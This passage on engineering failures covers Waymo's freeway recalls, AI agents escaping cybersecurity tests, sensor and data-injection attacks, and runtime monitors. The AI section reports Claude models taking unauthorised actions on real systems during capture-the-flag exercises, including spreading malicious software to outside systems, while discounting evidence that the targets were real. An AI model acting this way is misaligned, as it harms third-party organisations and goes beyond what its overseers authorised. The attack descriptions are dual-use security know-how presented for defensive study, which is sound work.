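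The repair did not work for long. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars entered closed lanes at least 11 times that autumn. Waymo says the new defect arises in unusual circumstances and has issued a separate recall for it. The company may be right that the cause is new, but for road workers behind the cones the failure is the same as in May.

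### California's ban and the November recalls

A spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, said that Waymo's driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The statement, reported in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, also mentions that the latest incidents came after restrictions and corrective action in response to those of 18 May, so the department was judging the corrective action as well as the cars.

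Two incidents led directly to the ban. Three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were conducting a traffic break, in which police vehicles hold back the traffic behind them. According to Rivers, it briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. A car whose model of traffic has no category for this manoeuvre might treat the patrol vehicle as a slow driver to overtake, though Waymo has not confirmed that explanation. (Sources disagree about the date of the Burlingame entries. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways, saying they pose an* (2026) gives 5 November, but KQED places them in the week of the ban, which fits the three entries on 9 November in the recall papers.)

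The order took effect on 11 November and applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). It will stay in place until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. Until then, the cars cannot be tested without a driver on the state's freeways, so much of the evidence will have to come from simulations, private tracks or other states. The order covers only California, but Waymo then stopped its freeway rides elsewhere too. A spokesperson said the company wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Safety problems had already halted Waymo's freeway rides in California once in 2026, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

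On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. The recall for closed freeway lanes had no final remedy, and the cars were still off the freeways at the end of the month. As with the floods, Waymo had reduced the operational design domain while its engineers looked for a better solution.

The other recall concerned junctions where a police officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that preceded it. A Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers calls the defect a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

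The software appears to have treated an instruction as valid only while the car could see the person giving it. This makes no difference in a test where the officer stays visible for as long as the instruction applies. But if a lorry drove between the car and the officer, the software would treat the instruction as over while it still applied. The Crazyflie's designers made a similar mistake when they treated the drone's reading as the real distance to the wall. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall, so it is too early to know whether this repair works.

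Reports differ on how many cars these recalls cover, mainly because they count different groups of cars. The June figure of 3,871 covers only cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Rivers and Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, give a November figure of 4,488, which includes cars with the sixth-generation system and appears to be the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway* mentions a report that also gave 3,871 for the November recalls, probably repeating the June number by mistake.

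### Fewer crashes on average

Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless very good. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026).

This result is compatible with the recalls. Most driving happens in situations the designers know well, and a computer handles them without getting drunk, tired or distracted. The many crashes it avoids there have the most effect on the average, because situations missing from the model are comparatively rare. A fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers overall and still fail repeatedly in one kind of place.

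An average over all roads can also hide a bad result on some of them. Suppose human drivers would have had 950 of their 1,000 crashes on city streets and 50 on freeways.

| | Human drivers | Driverless cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 950 | 114 | 88% fewer |
| Freeways | 50 | 66 | 32% more |
| All roads | 1,000 | 180 | 82% fewer |

There is no evidence that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers on freeways. The table shows only that the 82% figure cannot rule it out. A separate comparison for freeways could rule it out, but when the data end, Waymo had offered public freeway rides for less than eight months and had restricted them twice.

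The injury count also leaves out failures that happened to hurt nobody. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane entries in October and November, so they would have added nothing to the count even if the analysis had run to the end of the year. Eleven harmless entries are weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. If p is the chance that an entry injures someone, and each entry is independent of the others, the chance of 11 in a row without an injury is (1 − p)¹¹. Setting this equal to 0.05, as for the clean driving records, gives an upper bound of

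p = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24

The record is therefore compatible with an injury in nearly one out of four entries. The true risk is probably far lower, but the 11 entries cannot show that.

The entries were not really independent, either. Of the 24 in the sequence, 16 have an exact date, and 15 of those fall on three days. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a row of cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next, whereas a human driver may correctly read a row that the previous driver misread. Even if such failures are rare, a cluster of them is more dangerous than the same number spread over a year, because several cars may reach the same road crew before anyone can intervene.

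The comparison is also weak on deaths. By Kalra and Paddock's method, 270 million miles is barely enough to compare death rates, and only if the fleet has had no deaths. The figure of 95% fewer serious crashes, which Rivers attributes to Waymo, is encouraging, but fatal crashes are much rarer than serious ones, so the figure doesn't establish a lower death rate.

Human drivers also enter closed lanes and pass stopped school buses. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses before it decided on the 2025 recall. Nobody seems to have published a rate for human drivers entering construction zones, so Waymo's cars may do this less often than people. Still, a worker can usually stop a human driver by waving their arms, and the recall over hand signals suggests that this might not work reliably with a Waymo car.

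The 82% figure is good evidence for letting Waymo's cars keep driving on city streets, where they have driven most, and California did let them. It is weak evidence about how they drive in freeway construction zones, so California was right not to treat it as an answer to the closed-lane problem.

### AI agents that left their tests

Car companies know when their cars are on public roads, but in 2026 several AI companies discovered that agents they thought they were testing in isolation had been acting on real computers.

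Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first cases found among its Claude models. The company was measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, using "capture-the-flag" exercises in which an agent must break into a fictional organisation's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Testers usually switch off some of the safeguards that protect a released model to find out what the model itself can do. Switching them off is safe only if the exercise has no connection to anything real.

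Anthropic assumed that Claude had no access to the internet, and the instructions given to Claude described its environment as a simulation without internet access. But after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the exercises, the machines were connected to the internet.

The mistake could go unnoticed because an agent that finds the flag inside the exercise has no reason to go outside it. In the cases that went wrong, the agent typically could not reach its intended target and looked elsewhere. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access and found six, about one in 23,500, in which it had broken into real systems. Like the closed-lane entries, these failures were very rare but serious.

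Neither company was monitoring closely enough to notice at the time. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and found the six runs the next day. The runs had affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic reached had detected nothing. The review relied on an AI agent to search the records and missed a set of them, including a run from January. Anthropic found that run in August, then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

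### A false instruction and ignored evidence

People might naturally blame the incidents entirely on the internet connection. Anthropic nearly did so in July, when it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as people intend. The models acted on a false description of their surroundings. The Crazyflie's controller also had a false description of its surroundings, and nobody would call the drone reckless.

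Unlike the drone, the models had other evidence. They worked for between 10 and 34 hours and encountered many signs that the systems they were attacking were real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined three of the four incidents in depth. It withdrew the company's earlier explanation and concluded that the models had tended to discount this evidence.

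| Model | What its written reasoning said about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was a real company, but part of the exercise | Continued the attack in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It was part of a simulation | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's database |
| An unreleased research model | It was part of a copy of the internet, until late in the run | Broke into one company's system, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real |

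Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and did not reconsider as contrary evidence accumulated.

To separate the effect of the false instruction from the model's use of evidence, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and edited what it could see. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous, which suggests that the false instruction was not the whole cause. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model that had not seen the rest of the run, and these copies were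 much more likely to judge that the systems were real. The model was therefore able to interpret the evidence, but something about the preceding task had affected how it did so.

The other two models responded differently. Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that its main error was a wrong assumption about which targets were allowed, something the instructions had never specified. The research model carried on in most of its reruns. It had seemed the best behaved because it stopped by itself the first time, but that may have been luck.

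A separate incident supports the view that the misconfiguration was not the only problem. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

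Anthropic is right that its four incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated, so isolation is the most urgent fix and the simplest. But it fixes only one set of machines, and a model's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence remains wherever the model is used. Anthropic expects such behaviour to be unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to attack anything. It found no sign that the models had pursued their own goals or tried to hide what they did.

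With the drone, only the designers could be under what Di Placido and colleagues call a design illusion. An AI agent's instructions can also contain a false assumption, and the agent may rely on it despite evidence to the contrary. Correcting the designers' picture of the world therefore solves only part of the problem, because the agent must also be able to abandon a premise that its designers gave it.

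The test boundaries that Anthropic and three other leading developers relied on all failed within a few months. In July, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment, whereas in Anthropic's case the isolation was missing. OpenAI's models then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had confirmed an incident, and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google had as well.

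### Testing the repair

Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 incident as an exercise, this time without a route to real systems, and ran newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The lower rate is still high. If the situations are independent, a model that does something harmful in 30% of them has an 83% chance of doing so at least once in five (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83).

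Anthropic could not find a single cause of the tendency in the training of Mythos 5, but it found that the tendency had generally declined in its released models and that additional alignment training reduced it in a separate test. Its earlier tests missed the tendency because they had never combined mixed signs of whether the situation was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic now also runs tests like the rebuilt exercise before release.

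The new results are hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated. A model that can tell real systems from simulated ones might behave well on the real internet, but a model that always draws the convenient conclusion that its surroundings are simulated would produce the same results. The only experiment sure to distinguish the two would put real systems at risk. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results outside the test, and has agreed to let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigate the original incidents.

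## How attackers use what a model leaves out

Some people deliberately look for errors in a system's model to crash a drone, steal a secret or damage a factory. Nobody intended to mislead the systems in the earlier cases, where road workers' cones confused Waymo's cars and the moon over Thule looked like a missile attack.

An exploitable gap is a behaviour that meets three conditions: it is physically possible, the defender's model leaves it out, and an attacker can cause it. The false alarm at Thule met the first two but not the third, because the moon caused it and no attacker can control the moon. The Patriot's clock error met all three for any enemy who knew about it, since they only had to wait until a battery had been running for 20 hours before firing.

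The third condition depends on the attacker as well as the machine. An attack that requires someone to stand beside a robot with special equipment may be easy on a public pavement but nearly impossible inside a guarded warehouse.

### Why rarity stops protecting a system

Engineers can often accept a failure that is rare enough. Suppose a program fails on one input in a billion and receives one input a second from its surroundings. It will fail about once in 32 years. An attacker who has a copy of the program and can try a million inputs a second will try all billion in 17 minutes.

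The search is even shorter if each attempt gives a hint. In a number-guessing game where the other player answers "higher" or "lower", 30 guesses are enough to find any number up to a billion, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. At one guess a second, that takes half a minute.

Statistics from clean driving records therefore don't apply to attacks. The 3/n bound limits the chance of failure on a mile like those already driven, but an attacker chooses which mile to attack. An attacker who finds a failure can also repeat it at will on every machine with the same design.

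Programs that learn to recognise objects have the same weakness. Topcu and colleagues point out that attackers have fooled them with "adversarial examples", images designed to be misread. Even if a program recognises 99.9% of ordinary photographs correctly, its owner can infer little from that about how it will handle a picture altered to fool it.

Topcu and colleagues also argue that attackers have the advantage because they need only one vulnerability, while defenders have to deal with many. If a system has 100 weak points and its engineers have a 99% chance of fixing each one, the chance that they fix them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

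An attacker who gets a single attempt, with no hints and no copy to practise on, has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, no better than random. This is why many systems lock a user out after a few wrong passwords. This defence assumes that the attacker cannot practise elsewhere, which is unrealistic for a drone that anyone can buy.

### Sound and a drone's gyroscope

*Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son, Shin and colleagues, 2015) investigated whether sound could bring down a drone. A drone uses a gyroscope to measure how fast it is rotating, which helps it stay level. The gyroscope is usually a chip containing a tiny vibrating structure, and rotation changes the vibration. The structure has a resonant frequency, at which a weak push produces a large movement. Sound at that frequency shakes the structure, and the chip registers rotation that is not happening.

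The team tested 15 types of gyroscope from four manufacturers, according to the magazine Discover. Seven resonated at the frequencies the researchers played. When they played the right sound to a drone in flight, it fell almost at once.

The drone's controller can cause such a crash by working as designed. Suppose the gyroscope's output is wrong by 10 degrees per second for three seconds. The controller calculates that the drone has tilted by 30 degrees and corrects by tilting it 30 degrees the other way. Its designers allowed for small random errors in the readings but not for a large error that persists.

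An important limitation of the experiment is that the researchers attached their speakers directly to the drones. They estimated that a sound of 140 decibels could bring one down from about 40 metres. In open air, sound becomes about 6 decibels weaker each time the distance doubles, so shielding that weakens it by 10 decibels would reduce the 40 metres to about 13, and 20 decibels would reduce it to 4. Shielding uses this physical limit to force the attacker closer, but it adds weight and depends on nobody bringing a much louder speaker.

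Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) note in *Un-Rocking Drones* that shielding and circuit changes both require new hardware, so owners cannot easily apply them to existing drones. The researchers instead studied how to recover the true readings.

Another defence on the list is to vary the time between the chip's readings at random. If the chip takes 1,000 readings a second while something shakes it 1,001 times a second, each reading falls slightly later in the vibration's cycle than the last. Together the readings trace a slow wave that repeats once a second and looks like real movement, just as a wheel on film can appear to turn slowly. Random intervals break up this wave, provided the attacker cannot follow the timing.

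A second sensor could help, but only if it is a different type from the first. Two gyroscopes of the same type resonate at nearly the same frequency, so they may both show the same false rotation, just as a spare computer with the same specification repeats the first one's mistake. Jeong and colleagues also list sound attacks on accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, so they are not a safe choice either. A camera pointed at the horizon is better, at least in daylight.

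For this reason, *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of how systems that join software to machinery fail and recover, recommends combining sensors that work on different physical principles. This defence works only if an attacker cannot mislead both sensors in matching ways. When two sensors disagree, the drone can tell that one is wrong, but it needs a third sensor or some other evidence to determine which.

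Yongdae Kim, one of the drone researchers, later distinguished passive sensors from active ones in a talk described in The Register's *Want to bring down that pesky drone?* (2017). A passive sensor, such as a gyroscope, only measures its surroundings. An active sensor, such as radar or sonar, sends out a signal and measures what comes back. Attackers can interfere with both, but an active sensor can check for interference by occasionally, at random, sending nothing. If an echo still arrives, someone else must be producing it.

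Suppose a sonar skips one pulse in ten at random, and an attacker sends a false echo for every expected pulse. An echo that arrives when no pulse was sent reveals the attack. The attacker has a 90% chance of avoiding detection on any one expected pulse, but only a 0.5% chance over 50 in a row. This check works only if the attacker cannot detect a missing pulse quickly enough to hold back the false echo.

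### Weird machines

Attackers can also use states of a computer that its programmers never intended. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, Dullien starts from the machine a programmer has in mind, which has certain states and permitted moves between them. The programmer writes a program that imitates this machine on a general-purpose computer, which has vastly more possible states. Most of the computer's states have no meaning in the programmer's model, and Dullien calls these weird states. Programming mistakes, hardware faults and copying errors can put a computer into one.

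A computer in a weird state usually keeps running. It applies the program's ordinary instructions to data that the programmer never meant them to handle, and an attacker can influence the result by choosing the next input. The attacker's inputs then work like a program for a machine that nobody designed, called a "weird machine". According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, the term comes from a talk that described advanced attacks as finding and programming such a machine inside the target. Communications of the ACM traces the term to a change in how researchers explain these attacks. They used to blame a programmer's error, and now they also blame the target's own mechanisms, which attackers reuse.

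Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers, each a password and a secret. If someone sends a stored password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. A password has 32 binary digits (bits), so one guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching a particular password. Dullien lets the attacker change one bit, at a moment of their choice, anywhere in the server's memory except in a few working cells called registers.

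The memory has about 2.1 million bits. If only one of them were useful to a thief, about one random hardware fault in 2.1 million would hit it, whereas the thief would target it deliberately.

Dullien wrote the server in two ways. One stores the pairs of passwords and secrets as a linked list, in which every entry contains the address of the next. Changing one bit can make an address too large by one, so the program starts reading the next entry one cell late. The program then treats a secret as a password, and when it deletes the entry, it overwrites another user's password with a number that the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number and receives the other user's secret. All the instructions run in the correct order, so a defence that only checks their order would not detect the theft.

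The other version keeps the pairs in a plain row, with no addresses. Here Dullien proves that changing one bit helps the attacker no more than 10,000 extra exchanges with the server would. Even if the attacker used all of these to guess one password, the chance of success would be about 2.3 in a million. The proof covers every bit outside the registers and every moment when the attacker might change it, far too many combinations to test.

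Formal proof can be a very strong defence, but Dullien's proof assumes that the attacker changes only one bit, that the registers are safe, and that the program is secure when nobody changes anything. The safer version is also slower, since it may have to search all 5,000 places for a password.

Its program is 45 lines long, while *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023) puts the software in an autonomous vehicle at over 100 million. Designers can make a proof easier by keeping the part that has to be secure small and simple.

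Proofs also do not cover physics that the model leaves out, as Smith argued in the 1980s and Bulusu repeats. Even with a correct proof that the drone's controller always keeps it level when the gyroscope's errors are small, the right sound would still bring the drone down.

### False data that fit the model

An attacker who can alter a system's readings may not need to break its software. An electricity company, for example, cannot measure everything in its grid, so it calculates the grid's condition from a limited set of meters. The usual model is

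z = Hx + e

Here x is the list of quantities the company wants to know, z is the list of meter readings, H is a table of numbers describing how each reading depends on those quantities, and e is the list of small measurement errors. A computer finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings and those predicted from x̂. These differences, r = z − Hx̂, are called residuals. They are small when the readings agree with one another, so a large one suggests a faulty meter.

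Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can get past this check. The attacker chooses any false change c and adds Hc to the readings. Since Hc is exactly what the meters would show if the quantities had really changed by c, the best estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

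which are the same as before. The false data fit the model perfectly, so the check cannot distinguish them from a real change in the grid.

To illustrate the method, suppose two gauges measure the same pressure. The best estimate is the average of the two readings, and an alarm sounds if either reading differs from that average by more than 3.

| | Gauge 1 | Gauge 2 | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
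| No attack | 100 | 102 | 101 | −1 and +1 |
| Attacker adds 10 to gauge 1 | 110 | 102 | 106 | +4 and −4 |
| Attacker adds 10 to both gauges | 110 | 112 | 111 | −1 and +1 |

Changing one gauge's reading sets off the alarm, but changing both by the same amount makes the estimate wrong by 10 without changing the residuals. An attacker may also keep smaller mismatches below the alarm threshold.

Protecting either gauge would prevent the perfect attack, assuming nobody can reach that gauge or its cable. With more quantities, the company has to choose more carefully what to protect. Suppose one line supplies two branches, and the meters show 50 units on the first branch, 30 on the second and 80 on the main line. An attacker who adds 10 to the first reading and subtracts 10 from the second leaves the total at 80, so protecting only the main meter does not help. Protecting any two of the three meters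 does help, because the company can calculate the third value from them.

The result is serious for power companies because an attacker can introduce what Liu and colleagues call "arbitrary errors" into certain quantities. But the attacker needs to know H, and their version may be wrong. Suppose gauge 2 always reads 10% too high. The company's model accounts for this, but the attacker thinks the gauges are identical. Ignoring other errors, adding 10 to both readings now leaves residuals of about 0.5, which nobody would notice. Adding 100 leaves residuals of about 5, which sets off the alarm. Keeping H secret therefore gives some protection against large changes, as long as no employee or leaked document reveals it.

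### Attacks that no monitor can detect

The pressure check uses readings from a single moment. A better monitor would also use the laws that govern how the system changes, such as how fast a pump can fill a tank. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out which attacks even this kind of monitor must miss. In their model, an attack is undetectable if some normal condition of the system would have produced the same readings:

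y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) for every time t

Here y denotes the readings, x₁ is the true starting state, u is the attack, x₂ is some other possible starting state, and 0 means no attack. If an attack starting from x₁ produces the same readings as no attack starting from x₂, a monitor has to give the same answer in both cases. A more sophisticated monitor would not help, because the readings do not contain the information needed to distinguish them.

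Suppose a water tank's gauge has read one metre too high since the monitor was switched on. The readings match those of a tank that started with an extra metre of water, so the monitor cannot detect the error. If the false metre appeared suddenly during operation, a monitor that knew the pump's speed would detect it, because the pump could not fill the tank that fast. Physical limits like this rule out many false readings that a check of a single moment would accept. The defence works only if the monitor has the right figure for the pump and the attacker changes the reading faster than the pump could.

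A thief could take 10 cm of water an hour and add 10 cm an hour to the gauge's reading, so that the gauge would show the same level as it would without the theft. Pasqualetti and colleagues designed a similar theft from a reservoir in a model of a water network.

Pasqualetti and colleagues also considered monitors that send a secret test signal into the system. Suppose the operator secretly pumps an extra 20 cm of water into the tank. The real level and the reading both rise by 20 cm, because the thief is still adding only the amount stolen to the reading. The test does not detect the theft, and the thief does not need to know about the test. They proved that this holds for every system in their model, so in the worst case a test signal does not improve detection.

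A test signal does catch a cruder attack called a replay, in which the attacker records normal readings and plays them back. A thief who replayed yesterday's readings would be exposed because the extra 20 cm would be missing from them.

Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, used a replay. According to Bulusu, it recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and played them back to the operators while it drove the centrifuges to destructive speeds. A random test might have exposed the replay. An independent sensor, such as one measuring the centrifuges' vibration, might also have exposed it, as long as the attackers could not reach that sensor.

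The result about test signals is limited to systems whose equations are linear, meaning that the effects of separate causes add up. It also assumes an attacker who knows every number in those equations and the system's exact state at all times, and few real attackers know that much. Defenders can also use the theory to calculate how many parts of a system an attacker would have to control. The water thief, for example, has to control both the flow of water and the gauge. If the operator adds a flow meter to the pipe the thief is using, the thief has to falsify that as well.

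### Pushing a system outside its model

An attacker can also change what a sensor measures without touching the sensor. Bulusu lists this first among four gaps in research on such systems. Most defences assume that a machine will stay within the conditions its designers modelled, but an attacker may alter its load, friction or surroundings to push it into "poorly modeled regimes" while the readings stay within their normal range. The engineer who promised that a car would stop within 41 metres assumed a grip of at least 0.5, and an attacker could reduce that grip by making the road slippery.

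Suppose a drone has drifted slightly off course. Without any correction, its distance from the course would grow to 1.2 times as much at each step. The controller's correction removes 0.8 of the original distance, so 0.4 of it remains:

1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4

After five steps, a drift of 1 cm has shrunk to about 0.1 mm. Now suppose someone attaches a badly balanced load, which changes the 1.2 to 1.9. The controller still removes only 0.8, so the drift is multiplied by 1.1 at each step, and 1 cm becomes about 10 cm after 24 steps. Every reading is accurate, and the first few look normal.

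Engineers can design the controller to cope with a range of conditions. If it removes 1.5 times the distance instead of 0.8, the remaining factor is −0.3 without the load and 0.4 with it, so the drift shrinks in both cases. The minus sign means that the drone crosses to the other side of its course. This design adds the assumption that nobody can raise the 1.2 to 2.5 or more, where the drift would stop shrinking.

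They could also watch for changes in the factor itself, but a draining battery or an ordinary parcel can change how a drone flies too, and Bulusu considers telling such changes from an attack an open problem. The survey's referencing is careless (it gives the drone paper the wrong title), so its account of which subjects researchers have neglected deserves some caution, though its argument about loads and friction does not depend on those references.

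### When a safety response helps the attacker

Defenders may also have an incomplete model of their own system. Hamad and Steinhorst observe that engineers usually assess the risk of attack during design, using the information available then, so they miss attacks that emerge later. *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) adds that the documents describing old systems are often missing or out of date. An owner who does not know that two machines are connected cannot assess what an attacker could do with the connection.

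Security teams commonly map how an attacker could move from one computer to another until something in a factory fails. *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studies a less obvious omission from these maps, which is how people respond to the failure. Their response changes what the attacker can reach.

The study used a simulated version of the Tennessee Eastman plant, a standard test case in chemical engineering. Podder and colleagues combined three kinds of diagram:

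- An attack graph shows how an attacker can use one compromised computer to reach another.
- A fault tree shows how smaller faults combine into larger ones.
- An event tree shows the safety steps that follow a fault and what happens if each one is or isn't carried out.

One study modelled 32 faults, each with five or six safety steps, and used a planning program to search for a way an attacker in the office network could rupture a reactor.

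With only the attack graph and the fault tree, the program found a way to cause a pressure fault but no way to cause a rupture. When Podder and colleagues added the safety steps, it also found a way to cause a rupture. Under the procedure for a failed pressure sensor, operators inspect the plant's control program from a normally disconnected engineering workstation. Connecting it lets the attacker reach the workstation, and from there the settings that control pressure. Further faults then lead to the rupture. If the operators skip the inspection, this route does not exist.

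Operators still need to carry out inspections, because most faults are accidents and someone has to find the cause. The procedure is reasonable for a sensor that has failed by itself, but it assumes, without saying so, that nobody caused the failure on purpose. Podder and colleagues recommend keeping the workstation isolated from the rest of the network during the inspection. When they added this change to the model, the attack no longer worked.

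Podder and colleagues carried out the steps of the attack on a test system with real control software and a simulated reactor. They also proved that their method is complete, meaning it can find any route in the diagrams. This is another example of what Smith called relative consistency. If the diagrams had left out the workstation, the method would have reported that the reactor was safe. The method also covers only vulnerabilities that are publicly known, and it assumes that each safety step has a predictable result.

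The repair also assumes that the workstation is isolated. Anthropic and Irregular made a similar assumption about their test machines, and it was false. A plant can reduce its dependence on isolation with a mechanical relief valve, in which high pressure pushes against a spring and opens the valve without any software, so a false reading or malicious program cannot keep it shut. But someone still has to choose the valve's size using a model of how fast the pressure can rise, and an attacker who controls the plant may be able to make the pressure rise faster than any accident would.

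## Monitoring a system in operation

Engineers cannot foresee every change or attack before a system enters service, so they must also check it while it runs. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, cite the argument that nobody can prove enough about a complex, highly automated system at the design stage. A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system in operation and signals when a stated condition fails. How early it signals depends largely on which condition the engineers choose.

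### What to monitor

A monitor can check outcomes, requirements, the system's internal state or the assumptions behind its design. The Crazyflie drone, which had to stay 200 mm from the wall, could have had one monitor of each kind.

| What the monitor checks | Condition for the drone | When it signals |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | The drone has not touched a wall | After a collision |
| Requirements | The estimated distance is at least 200 mm | When the estimate falls too low |
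| Internal state | The battery, motors and processor are within their normal limits | When a part begins to fail |
| Design assumptions | The estimated distance agrees with a separate measurement to within 20 mm | When the estimate becomes unreliable |

When the drone's position estimate was wrong, the outcome monitor would have signalled only after the drone hit the wall. The requirement monitor would not have signalled at all, because it would have used the same wrong estimate as the controller. The internal monitor would have found every part working. Only the assumption monitor could have signalled before the impact.

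Outcome monitors are still necessary because they work even if nobody has thought of the cause of a problem, whereas an assumption monitor works only if someone has written the assumption down.

### A requirement that holds until the crash

The drone's requirement monitor would have failed because its data were wrong. *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems* (Aniculăesei, 2024) shows that a requirement monitor can miss a failed assumption even when its data are correct.

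The example is a model of a service robot that travels along three parallel lanes among moving obstacles. The robot's top speed is 4 units of distance per step, and it needs four steps to brake to a standstill. It decides when to brake on the assumption that no obstacle moves faster than 2. The safety requirement is that the robot must be standing still whenever an obstacle in its lane is within 1 unit:

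same lane and |x_O − x_R| ≤ 1 ⇒ v_R = 0

Here x_O and x_R are the positions of the obstacle and the robot, and v_R is the robot's speed. Obstacles can pass a stationary robot, so in the model a collision counts only if the robot is moving. A model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach, confirmed that the robot meets this requirement if the assumption about speed is true.

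Aniculăesei then let some obstacles move at speeds of up to 3 without changing the robot. The requirement does not include the obstacles' speed, so its monitor could not detect the change. In one run, the robot happened to stop in time despite the faster obstacles, and the monitor reported no failure. In another, an obstacle came within 1 unit while the robot was still moving. The monitor reported the failure at that step, when it was too late to brake.

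The assumption monitor compares the obstacles' observed speed with the limit of 2. The next table shows two runs that begin identically. An obstacle in the neighbouring lane reaches a speed of 3 at step 1, which sets off the monitor. The obstacle in the robot's own lane speeds up at step 2.

| Step | Robot brakes at the alarm: speed | Gap ahead | Robot brakes one step later: speed | Gap ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
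| 0 | 4 | 24 | 4 | 24 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 | 4 | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The robot that braked at the alarm stopped in time. The robot that waited one step was still moving when the gap shrank to 1, which broke the requirement. A requirement monitor would have reported no problem in either run until then.

The early warning was partly luck, because it came from an obstacle that was not in the robot's way. If the obstacle ahead had been the only one to speed up, the assumption monitor would have signalled at step 2, and the robot would have braked exactly as it did in the run that ended badly.

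The alarm also stopped at step 4 of that run, just as the collision happened, because the obstacle ahead had slowed to 2. It should have continued according to the thesis's own formula, which uses the highest speed observed so far, but the example uses current speeds. The formula is safer because an obstacle that has moved at 3 can do so again.

Proving that the robot is safe among faster obstacles, which is the alternative to monitoring, can take too much memory. The model checker ran out when Aniculăesei raised the speed limit from 2 to 3 throughout the model. The monitor compares two speeds, which takes almost no computing, and engineers can test it before release by sending obstacles past it at 2.5, 3 and 3.5.

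### What each monitored condition needs

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through a physical body, lists five things engineers should specify for each condition they monitor. The Patriot battery at Dhahran missed a Scud because its clock error grew the longer the system ran. It could have had a very simple monitor of this kind.

| What to specify | For the Patriot |
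|---|---|
| The assumption | Nobody runs the battery long enough for it to lose its targets |
| The signal, and how often to update it | Hours since the last restart, updated every minute |
| The threshold | 8 hours |
| The response, and its deadline | A restart of 60 to 90 seconds, before 20 hours have passed |
| The authority who confirms or resolves the problem | The battery's commander |

The Army's warning about "very long run times" had no threshold, so crews could not tell whether it applied to them. With a threshold of 8 hours, they would have had 12 hours to choose a quiet moment to restart.

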